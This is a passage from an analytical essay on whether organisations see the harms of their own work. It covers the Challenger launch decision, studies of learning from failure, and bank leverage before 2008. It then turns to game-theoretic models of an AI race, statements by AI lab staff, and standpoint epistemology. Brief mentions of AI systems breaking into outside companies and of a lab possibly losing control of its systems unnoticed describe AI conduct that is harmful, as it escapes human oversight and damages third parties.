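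NASA's managers did not like the argument. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Presidential Commission that somebody asked him to quantify his concern and he could not. Somebody else pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F (24°C). George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

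Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and muted the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly showed his photographs again and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad, but both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation.

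Engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but Boisjoly testified that on that night they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. They could not prove this, because damaged rings had held before. Lund's testimony is more useful here because he was one of the people who made the decision. He said he had not realised until days afterwards that the roles had switched, and added, "I should have detected that, but I did not."

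Nobody at the other two sites knew that Thiokol's engineers still objected, because the engineers had spoken while the line was muted. The engineers did not know that people elsewhere were expecting a cancellation. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle office at Marshall, chose not to tell the officials above him about the dispute. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

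Better evidence was available that night, but nobody had assembled it. The engineers compared one cold flight with one warm one. After the accident, two investigators without engineering training plotted every flight against temperature. The commission's table shows damage or heat marks on the segment joints in all four launches below 65°F, but in only three of the nineteen warmer launches whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven affected would have been about 1 in 250.

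Challenger took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C). It broke up after 73 seconds, and all seven people aboard died.

### Whether the managers knew

Vaughan began her research expecting to find the "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind" that the commission's report had suggested, she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She then went through records that included more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, and found that actions the commission had treated as breaches followed NASA's rules. She reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the conference expecting further damage to the rings but no catastrophe. She concluded that the disaster came from mistake rather than misconduct.

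Allinson, who reviewed her book for a journal of business ethics, finds that word offensive. He points out that by her own account top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system". NASA had also chosen the booster that its evaluators ranked last of four for design, largely because it was cheap, and had dropped plans for escape rockets. Nobody had told the crew about the O-rings. Allinson regards these as choices, and thinks a manager should have broken the rules if following them led to disaster. He insists that the burden of proof always lay with those who wanted to put lives at risk, whatever the mood of the conference.

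Most of this concerns blame. It shows that NASA's leaders ranked safety below money and schedule for years, which Vaughan hardly denies, but not that anyone on the telephone call expected the shuttle to explode. A calculating manager who expected an explosion would have waited for warmer weather, because NASA stood to lose a shuttle, its crew and perhaps the whole programme. So Vaughan is probably right about what people believed that night, but her evidence has a weakness, because participants had strong reasons to say afterwards that they had not foreseen a catastrophe.

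The commission found that as the joint problems grew, NASA "minimized them in management briefings and reports", which is harder to explain as pure mistake. Someone who softens bad news for a superior may not be lying, but the structure of the organisation does not fully explain his conduct either. Vaughan herself says that production pressure affected engineers and managers before they began to reason consciously. That comes close to motivated belief, since people who have to keep a schedule have a reason to see 0.005 inches of rubber as a margin of safety.

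Almost everyone involved had noticed the damage to the O-rings but misjudged it, so another inspection would have added little. NASA missed a danger to itself, and a company that endangers strangers gets even less warning from its own record. For example, a van with worn tyres eventually ends up in a ditch, but a near miss with a pedestrian leaves no damage to the van for the company to notice.

### Whether failure teaches more than success

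If success misleads organisations, those that have failed should do better afterwards. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested this using more than 4,600 orbital launches, 426 of which failed, by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. They estimated how an organisation's past successes and failures changed the odds that its next launch would succeed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, and after a year they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that Madsen and Desai found little learning from success, though they did not rule it out in other settings.

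These results may be due in good part to the method. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder invented a series of 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so that nobody could be learning anything. They then applied the usual method in this field, which predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. The results appeared to show strong learning from failure. When they repeated the exercise with 1,000 such series, most of the results were statistically significant.

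To see why, take all the attempts that an organisation makes after exactly two failures. This group ends with the third failure, which raises the count to three. It is therefore a string of successes followed by one failure, which comes when the tally of successes is highest. The same is true of every group except perhaps the last. A line fitted to such data will show failure becoming more likely as successes accumulate. Because the overall failure rate is flat, the fit has to offset this by giving past failures a protective effect. Random numbers therefore appear to support both halves of the theory, that success breeds complacency and that failure teaches.

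The standard significance tests also assume that values settle around an average. Running totals keep drifting, so the tests give false positives far too often.

Bennett and Snyder next studied more than 111,000 American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. The usual method again suggested that hospitals learned from deaths. They then replaced the running totals with a simpler test of whether a death within a day of one transplant lowered the risk for the next patient at the same centre. If anything, the risk rose, from a little over 1% to nearly 2%, although the estimate is imprecise. The test could miss learning that takes years, and deaths close together at a hospital may share a cause, such as a staff shortage.

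They list Madsen and Desai's paper among those that use a similar method, but did not reanalyse its data. Madsen and Desai gave older experience less weight, which may reduce the problem with running totals. Their finding could be correct, but for now it is weak support for the claim that organisations learn less from success than from failure, and the figures of 89% and 34% are much too precise to rely on.

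NASA's later history fits poorly with the idea that organisations learn from failure. In 2002 insulating foam broke off the shuttle Atlantis during launch and struck a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA barely investigated. In January 2003 foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing another crew of seven. This time investigators went through 30,000 documents. People in the field call an event like the one on Atlantis a near miss. Near misses are hard to classify because they can be counted as successes, since everyone came home, or as failures that luck interrupted. Benton took the second view of Anthropic when he attributed its better record partly to luck.

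Vaughan, who worked for the Columbia investigation, found the old pattern almost intact. Foam had been coming off for years, and the programme's manager told reporters after the accident, "We were comfortable with it." After Challenger, NASA had replaced managers, tracked faults better and brought astronauts into launch decisions. But its safety staff still got their funding from the activities they oversaw, and outside budget cuts undid other improvements. Apparently, an organisation can learn a great deal about a faulty part, such as Challenger's seal, and still not understand how it came to trust it.

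### The same account applied to AI

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate together in AI development. Developers race one another, and so do their governments. When a model passes its tests and causes no incident, its developer takes this as confirmation that both the model and the tests are sound, and each release without an incident makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. Safety researchers work apart from the people who set release dates. The companies also write, carry out and enforce most of the policies that are supposed to restrain them, and only they have much of the expertise needed to check their work.

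The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes mainly from public resignations, company policies and general research on AI, none of which shows how anyone at a laboratory came to accept a particular risk. Vaughan, by contrast, could follow the decisions about one seal for almost a decade. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full record of such a drift exists only after the disaster, and that the facts they cite also fit organisations that are learning and adapting under difficult conditions.

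That concession matters for Challenger too. NASA's engineers found unexpected faults on many parts of every shuttle and decided that most were acceptable, and they were right about the great majority. Relaxing a rule after experience is often what a competent organisation should do. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters as their cases (the others are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the 737 MAX), and they acknowledge that these cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and others, which found the same dynamics in 33 studies of oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But those studies had already applied the concept of drift, so the review shows that it can be used in many industries, not how many organisations bend a rule without coming to harm.

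A rocket engineer can measure a burnt O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. But AI developers know far more about this kind of danger than NASA did in 1985, and some of them publish more about it than anybody else. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help while the structure stays the same, though they concede that this is "easier to assert than to verify".

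They count the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. It fits their theory less well than they suggest, because an attack that makes headlines interrupts a run of success, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its work. A better test would be how a company treats the fifth or sixth incident of the same kind. Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether developers rewrite their safety policies when new evidence of danger appears or when a rival releases a model.

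## The view that insiders see the harm and cannot stop alone

On this view, successful people notice the harm, judge it correctly and trace it to the competition, but stopping alone would only remove them from the competition. A bank or an AI developer may expect a disaster and still go ahead, because stopping would hand its business to a rival. NASA, by contrast, could have postponed Challenger's launch without losing it to a rival.

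Charles Prince, chief executive of the bank Citigroup, made the best-known statement of this view in July 2007. In an interview quoted by TIME, he said that things would get complicated when the money dried up, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about leveraged loans, which private equity firms used to buy companies, though people often assume he meant the mortgages that nearly brought down the banks a year later. Terms on leveraged loans had become very loose, and some lenders no longer made borrowers limit their other debts or keep a minimum of cash.

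Prince later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to find the causes of the crash, that private equity firms were driving hard bargains and that it was "not credible for one institution to unilaterally back away". Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup’s Chuck Prince Confirms That Risky Behavior Drives Out Prudent* (2010) argues that Prince's remark about dancing was an admission that risky behaviour wins when risk is rewarded. Prince also told the commission that he had suggested that regulators tighten lending standards for all the banks. If that is right, he had seen the danger and spoken about it, but could not act alone.

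But Prince gave this explanation after the crash, when it was less embarrassing to have been trapped than to have been wrong, and he had been partly wrong. He saw the danger in buyout lending but misjudged how soon it would arrive. In the 2007 interview he also said that so much money was available that trouble in subprime mortgages would not disrupt the boom, but the market for repackaged buyout loans seized up that summer. He missed a larger danger in Citigroup's mortgage securities. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he says he did not see it at all, and he thinks he "would have sounded like a lunatic" if he had told his traders in early 2007 to sell their top-rated holdings. That autumn the estimated loss on them rose from a few hundred million dollars to $8 billion within 72 hours, and he resigned.

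At least one firm, the investment company PIMCO, did back away from mortgages on its own. It was one of the country's largest managers of bundles of mortgage-backed securities. According to *The Madness*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, PIMCO announced that it would manage no new deals, partly because loan quality was getting worse. PIMCO survived, and other firms went on making the deals. So "cannot stop alone" was true of PIMCO only in the sense that the harm would continue without it, not in the sense that stopping would ruin it.

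The sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American corporations for *Moral Mazes* (1988) and found that they learned to set their private moral judgement aside at work. One former executive told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you". These managers may still have seen the harm, since they had to have a moral judgement to set it aside. Prince blamed his competitors, but the pressure on these managers came from their superiors. A rule binding every bank might have freed Prince, but it would not have helped a manager whose boss did not want to hear about the problem.

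### Two firms that know the danger

Suppose two AI developers know exactly how dangerous their race is. A sole leader gains 10, two developers that keep the same pace gain 5 each, and a laggard gains nothing. Each developer that goes fast adds a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost both of them 20, so its speed takes 2 off the expected payoff of each. One developer's payoffs are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
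|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 5 | −2 |
| It goes fast | 8 | 1 |

Each developer gets 3 more by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 5 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about the danger would not change the outcome, because the developers have already taken the danger fully into account.

A developer that wrongly thinks the risk is zero would also go fast. It expects going fast to yield 10 instead of 5 if the rival is careful, and 5 instead of 0 if the rival is not. An outsider who watches only how the two developers behave cannot tell whether they fail to see the risk or see it and cannot stop alone.

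In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) gets the same result from a more general model. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions give it a better chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player with stricter restrictions than that lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes them too. In any stable outcome, all the players are equally lax, even if some fear the catastrophe far more than others. Only the most reckless player's preferences determine how lax they can be.

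The two-firm example can also show how much danger would stop a developer. Speed gains a developer 5 in the market whatever its rival does, but raises its expected loss from disaster by 20 times the risk that its own speed adds, so it will stop on its own only if it thinks it is adding more than 25 percentage points of risk. If the loss from disaster were 100 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 5 points, and both developers would stop without any rule. So people who fear extinction and keep racing probably think their own company adds little to the danger. They can believe this however frightened they are, if they are convinced that a rival would take the same risk anyway.

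### Whether a firm will accept a rule for everyone

A rule that makes both developers go carefully gives them an option they don't have in the race. For the developer that understands the danger, the rule raises the payoff from 1 to 5. The developer that sees no danger expects 5 either way, so it will oppose the rule if complying is even a small burden. A firm's willingness to accept a rule that binds everyone is therefore some evidence of what it believes about the danger.

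The test can mislead in both directions. Suppose one developer is 95% sure of winning if both go fast. It expects to gain 9.5 from the market and lose 4 to the risk, which leaves 5.5. It will oppose a rule that brings the two level at 5, even though it knows the danger. (It would accept a rule that let it keep its lead.) A developer that sees no danger may want a rule because it hurts a rival. If a licensing scheme costs it 1 but drives the other company out, it ends up with 9 instead of 5. David Sacks accused Anthropic of something like this. Support for a rule is better evidence that a company sees the danger when the company would lose more from the rule than its competitors would. Support for a particular bill is also better evidence, since a company can call for regulation in general while its lobbyists oppose each proposal.

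Before the crash, American bank regulators drafted guidance telling lenders to be more careful with risky mortgages, which provided a rough test of this view. Banks that saw the danger but could not stop alone should have welcomed the guidance. The American Bankers Association replied that it overstated the risk, which suggests that much of the industry saw little danger. But the Federal Reserve did not regulate stand-alone mortgage lenders. Susan Bies, then one of its governors, told the inquiry there was real concern that tightening standards only for the banks it regulated would put them at a disadvantage. A bank that saw the danger clearly could therefore also have objected to guidance that did not cover its least careful competitors.

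### The Chicago model

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends this reasoning to any number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

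Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if any of them succeeds. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same happens in the two-firm example if each fast developer adds a 20% risk instead of 10%. If both race, each gets −3, but a developer that drops back while its rival races gets −4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses methods for valuing investments under uncertainty and finds a similar "suicide region". It argues that well-designed legal liability could still deter a company from releasing an unsafe system.

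Giving every firm in the race more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make the result safer when there are only a few competitors, because firms can then spend on both speed and safety, but it makes the result more dangerous when there are many.

Polborn's two models differ on how the number of firms affects risk. In the 2025 model, two players are the worst case if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. A player's temptation to loosen its restrictions is then roughly proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. It falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten, because a little extra strength is less likely to decide the winner when there are many rivals. Restraint uses no resources in that model, whereas safety and speed draw on the same budget in the 2026 model. A government that wanted to merge AI companies to improve safety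 would need to know which assumption is more realistic.

A company can achieve more by acting alone in the 2026 model than in the two-firm example, where a careful developer falls behind. If one firm in the model can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors respond by slowing down too, and all of them may gain.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also finds that restraint is possible. It models two firms that can change speed at any time and that risk disaster once their technology advances beyond what is known to be safe. If the firms are tied, they can both pause while they are only slightly past that point, but they race if they are far past it. Racing at full speed throughout can also be self-sustaining, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology.

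A truce between firms can last because they will compete again. If the two-firm race has many rounds and breaking the truce once ends it for good, the firm that breaks it gains 3 now and loses 4 in every later round. It does better to keep the truce if the chance of another round is always at least 3 in 7. A company that expects the first self-improving AI to settle the contest expects no later rounds, so it has much less reason to hold back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier models, that hidden capabilities also make a slower pace harder to sustain.

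Some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that they need not be hypocrites or unusually public-spirited, because common rules would relieve each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety. This explanation is coherent, but the model assumes that firms understand the risk, so it can't show that real firms do.

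### What people at AI companies say

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Jacob Coxon is a useful witness because he did not work on safety. He spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage when a model gains most of its general abilities. When he resigned, he wrote that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He also said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that, without shares, he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

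Coxon blames the race more than his last employer. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Common Dreams, that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest but did not want to take part in an industry-wide rush towards AI that can improve itself. He would like the leading companies to at least agree not to accelerate that work. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that he definitely regrets his part in building the technology, and that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that there is a decent chance of the whole thing going wrong. He may have known about the danger for some time before he felt it. If so, the line between seeing a harm and missing it is less sharp than the two-firm example implies.

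His former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger believes Anthropic is doing its best, but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, gave a similar account, saying that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that more senior employees are generally more concerned (Washington Times, 2026). If he is right, competition has not filled the top jobs with the least worried people, contrary to the selection argument. But this is one researcher's impression, and the senior people he knows may mostly work on safety.

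Benton writes that safety researchers think they can either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. He also points out that companies could currently face antitrust liability if they agreed to slow down together.

Pachocki sounds less trapped than this. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others. He would like auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce limits on everyone.

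This is good evidence that many insiders see the danger and believe it is real. It is weaker evidence of how many do, because worried people have more reason to post about it. Coxon says he found broad agreement among the "many" colleagues he consulted before leaving, but he may have chosen people who were likely to sympathise. The long list of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* at least shows that the concern is not limited to a few eccentrics.

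### Whether feeling trapped is convenient

The belief that somebody worse would replace them is useful to people who want to carry on. A researcher who holds it can keep the work, the colleagues and the shares, and even think that leaving would be irresponsible. Bengio once reassured himself that the danger was remote. Someone who knows too much to believe that can still take comfort in being unable to prevent the danger. The belief about being replaced is also hard to disprove, because a company that never slows down doesn't find out how its rivals would have responded.

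Everyone in the race can make the same excuse. Researchers say someone else would take their jobs, and companies say their competitors would carry on. Axios quotes Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, as saying that the United States cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Any of them could be right about the others, but two rivals can't both be right in claiming to be the more careful one.

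OpenAI's version of this belief predates the current race. Pachocki recalls that around 2017 the company sought far more computing power because it thought this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence how AGI turned out. He now gives nearly the same reason for working on self-improving AI. Far fewer companies were competing in 2017, and OpenAI's success did much to attract the others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that the gains from winning may be smaller than they look. If so, the companies are partly creating the race they believe they cannot stop alone, and racing may not be in their own interest.

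*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects the usual description of the race, and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. In the two-firm example, a developer that believes its own speed adds more than 25 percentage points of risk does best to stop, whatever its rival does. It can then no longer excuse continuing by saying that it is trapped.

Still, a convenient belief can be true. PIMCO's withdrawal did not save the mortgage market, and if one developer stopped tomorrow, several others would probably continue. Also, not everyone who describes the trap profits from it. Coxon gave up his shares, and Benton says that Hubinger was working on these problems long before there was money in them. A company that says it is trapped could make its claim more credible by publishing in advance what assurances from its rivals would be enough for it to slow down.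 It could also ask the government for permission to negotiate a joint slowdown, since antitrust law is one of the obstacles.

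## Whether insiders or outsiders are better placed to see

Coxon, Benton and Pachocki all learned about the danger by working inside an AI laboratory, which is a good argument that insiders see a harm best. A parcel company knows how hard its vans brake at every junction in the city, while a resident may know about only a couple of junctions. The company also employs people who can tell a faulty sensor from a dangerous driver. Insiders can also see failures early. Leon Ray objected to the shuttle's booster joint more than eight years before Challenger broke up. The gap between insiders and outsiders may be wider still in AI, since Benton thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. Some developers argue that nobody can study the danger from a distance. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* compares this to spaceflight, where engineers can examine a craft's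 safety on the ground but can't really test it without going to space.

Residents, by contrast, lose little if the council finds that same-day delivery is dangerous, so they have less reason to hope that it isn't. They also see effects that the company doesn't. Someone who lives beside the school crossing may see children jump back from the kerb every afternoon, but the company's data don't show this because the vans neither hit anything nor brake. Outsiders also sometimes ask questions that experts have overlooked. Two investigators without engineering training were the first to plot every shuttle flight's O-ring damage against temperature, though they did so after the accident and used records that NASA and its contractors had collected.

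People outside a company can still have a stake in the answer. A rival does, and so does a campaigner who raises money by sounding the alarm. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares after four months there, but Axios reports that he still has shares in OpenAI. (A slowdown across the industry would presumably make those worth less, so if anything they make his warning more credible.)

### Who doubts a technology most

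In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The specialists who produced the knowledge had plenty of doubts, because they knew the assumptions and awkward test results behind each figure. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures had far fewer doubts. People who were alienated from the programme or backed a competing weapon, such as the bomber, had the most. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty at a middle distance from the work the certainty trough.

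If AI development follows the same pattern, people who rely on a laboratory's test results without having run the tests, such as investors and ministers, are likely to be the most confident, and the researchers are likely to be more worried. Samuel Marks's impression that senior employees are generally more concerned fits this pattern. So does the Challenger case, in which the engineers who knew the seals best argued for a delay the night before the launch.

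Myanna Lahsen challenged the idea after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. She found it hard to say who counted as a producer, because many groups contribute to a large climate model and a scientist who builds one part is a user of all the others. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their own models' shortcomings. Someone who has spent years building a model may have grown attached to it, unlike an atmospheric scientist who compares it with real weather.

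Both difficulties arise in AI. A researcher who trains a model relies on safety tests that another team designed, and may know little more about them than an investor does. MacKenzie's curve shows how certain people are, not whether they are right. NASA's engineers had doubts about the seals for years and still accepted them flight after flight.

Surveys that compare experts with the public have the same limitation. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public was also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (64% compared with 39%). Pew asked its questions in 2024, before the break-ins and resignations of 2026.

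The experts may have been more hopeful because they understood the technology better, or because people who expect little good from AI seldom make a career in it. University experts were less confident than those at private companies that companies would develop AI responsibly, which might reflect either what they knew or who paid them. The question about positive effects also mixes facts with values. A well-paid researcher and a call-centre worker could agree on every fact about AI and still give different answers, because they expect AI to affect them differently. To find out which group sees better, one would need to ask both for predictions that can be checked later, such as how many times AI systems will break into outside companies by a certain date. Pew did find that more than half of both groups worried that government regulation would not go far enough.

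### Standpoint theory

The most developed philosophical argument for outsiders is standpoint theory, the view that people in subordinate positions can come to know things about a social system that the dominant tend to miss. Nancy Hartsock adapted it from Karl Marx in *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983). Marx thought that an employer sees wages as a fair exchange, while a worker can see what happens afterwards on the factory floor. Hartsock applied this to the division of labour between men and women. Women did most of the work of feeding, cleaning and raising people, and men who depended on that work could take it for granted. She thought women's experience could therefore support a more accurate account of society as a whole, not only of women's lives.

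Hartsock thought that people have to gain this knowledge through analysis and political struggle, because the dominant group's picture of society shapes everyone's life, including the lives of those it misrepresents. Critics often miss this. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, writes that standpoint theorists do not hold that marginalised people automatically know better, and adds that such a claim could not explain why some of them sincerely accept ideologies that oppress them. A parcel driver may blame careless colleagues for the accidents, just as his manager does. He is better placed than the manager to discover that the schedule causes them, but he may first have to compare notes with drivers at other companies. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, distinguishes the advantage of having a certain social position from the advantage of having achieved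 a standpoint, and defends both.

Sandra Harding turned the idea into advice for researchers in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991). Ordinary scientific checks are good at catching errors that differ between researchers, because someone else repeats the work and gets another answer, but bad at catching assumptions that all the researchers share. Five parcel companies that rely on one consultant's report have this problem. Harding proposed starting research from the lives of people the researchers' group tends to overlook, and examining the researchers' assumptions as critically as their evidence. She called the result "strong objectivity". On her account, a manager could learn to do this, but he would have to start by taking the drivers' experience seriously.

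Patricia Hill Collins's *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986) describes people who are both insiders and outsiders. Black women who worked as servants in white American households saw those families up close but knew they would never belong to them. Collins thought Black women in academic sociology were in a similar position, because they had learned the discipline's methods and could notice where its account of Black families did not match what they knew. David Robinson's position at OpenAI was a little like this. According to Talking Points Memo, he was neither a programmer nor a product of Silicon Valley, and his job was to explain the models to outsiders. This gave him an unusual view of the company, but he led a team there and the company was rich, so he was not subordinated like the women Collins wrote about.

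*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists several reasons why oppressed people might understand oppression better than others do. They tend to have more informative experiences of it, more incentive to learn about it, and contact with others who know about it. Each reason applies only partly to people injured by a competitive system. A pedestrian with a broken leg knows what the harm is like and wants it to stop, but may not know which company's schedule caused the accident.

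Susan Hekman objected that Hartsock treated women as though they all had the same experience, which Hartsock firmly denied. Another difficulty is that people are subordinate in some ways and dominant in others, and it seems odd to look for the best knowledge by finding whoever is most oppressed. Uma Narayan pointed out that oppression often includes being denied an education. *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong, 2024) sets beside the standpoint view a simpler explanation of why outsiders help. A mixed group may do better because its members differ, even if none of them sees better than the rest. If so, a parcel company should have drivers on its safety committee but would have no reason to give their opinion extra weight.

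### A model in which the people nobody listens to learn more

Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, offers an unusual explanation of how a subordinate group could come to know more than the dominant group. The subordinate group doesn't have to have any special experience, as long as the dominant group ignores its reports.

Suppose three managers and three drivers are testing a new way of planning routes. With the old way, half of all days are safe, meaning that they pass without a dangerous incident. Everyone knows that the new way will give either 60% or 40% safe days, and in fact it gives 60%. Each day, each person uses the new way if they think it is probably better, and otherwise uses the old one. Nobody learns anything about the new way from a day on the old one. All six start out 70% confident that the new way is better and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a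 probability given new evidence. From that starting point, one safe day raises a person's confidence to 78%, while three dangerous days in a row lower it to 41%, and the person stops using the new way.

When everyone shares results, all six will give up the new way after the first day if at least five get a dangerous result, which has about a 4.1% chance of happening. Nobody then tests the new way, so they never discover that they were just unlucky.

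Now suppose that the managers ignore the drivers' results while the drivers still listen to the managers. The managers give up if all three of them have a bad day, which happens 6.4% of the time. The drivers still give up 4.1% of the time, but they benefit from the managers' stubbornness, because in nearly half of those cases the managers are still testing the option and their later results may change the drivers' minds. All six stop after the first day only 2.3% of the time.

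Wu simulated this with groups of 3 to 18 people who started with random levels of confidence, running each version 10,000 times. The ignored group reached the truth more often and sooner than the dominant group, and usually more often than people in a community where everyone listened. The dominant group did worse than it would have by listening, and so did the community as a whole, because it succeeds only if both groups do.

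In another version, people's contacts were mostly within their own group. The ignored group still found the truth more often, even when its members had no more sources of information than the others, though it generally took longer. When the dominant group merely discounted the other group's evidence, both groups found the truth equally often, but the discounted group found it sooner.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that the ignored group can see the dominant group's evidence. Drivers might hear the results of their managers' tests, but injured pedestrians never see the company's braking data. Wu acknowledges that a group without such access is isolated and may learn less. The model also gives everyone the same question, so it leaves out what people learn from experiences the dominant group never has, which was Hartsock's main concern. In a discussion of the model in *Cognitive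 Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kevin Zollman, whose work Wu built on, considers how to tell when a network model fits a real social system.

Wu also points out that the mathematics is the same when a group withholds its evidence as when others ignore it. Industrial scientists who read academic research and keep their own results secret get the same advantage as the drivers. An AI company that studies everything universities publish and says little about its own models is in this position, so in this case insiders have the advantage in Wu's model. Withholding also creates another prisoner's dilemma. Wu finds that each group learns most when it alone withholds, less when everyone shares, and least when only the others withhold.

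### Whether safety-minded staff should leave AI companies

In a letter of 8 October 2026, Bengio asks staff who put safety first to leave frontier developers. He concedes that they have far more information and resources than the public and that this is a real reason to stay, but he thinks other considerations outweigh it. He argues that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Amodei had just given the UN Security Council speeches very similar to his own, yet he does not think they act like people who believe they have a choice. Bengio is also recruiting, since he says that organisations without shareholders, such as his own LawZero, lack time and "people like you".

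Bengio mostly assumes that the staff can see the danger, and asks them what they are contributing to. Very little of his argument is about who sees it better. His own history also gives little support to the idea that outsiders do, since he was working at a university in Montreal, outside the frontier companies, when he played the danger down.

Eleven months earlier, Carlsmith (2025) had made a detailed case for working inside an AI company. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* explains why Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at a grant-making foundation, was joining Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. He had been writing about frontier AI from a distance and wanted direct contact with how people develop it. He also thought that AI companies are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, such as sharing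 credible evidence of danger. He judged that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. But he put the chance that such technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk.

Carlsmith expected his job at Anthropic to affect his judgement, because people absorb the views of those around them. He had already published many of his main opinions, so he and others can compare his later ones with them. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. He also got the company to agree that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there. But he would not promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', since his colleagues might be right.

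Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic, at least for now, and readers argued with him about it. One thought that a person who helps judge whether a model is safe should not lose a fortune by finding that it isn't. Another Anthropic employee replied that the shares hardly influenced his own decisions. He worried more about the effect of his friends, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. Someone reasonably answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. If the employee is right about himself, paying safety staff in cash instead of shares would leave most of the bias in place. Carlsmith points out that a cash salary can bias people too, since they may not want to risk it by making trouble.

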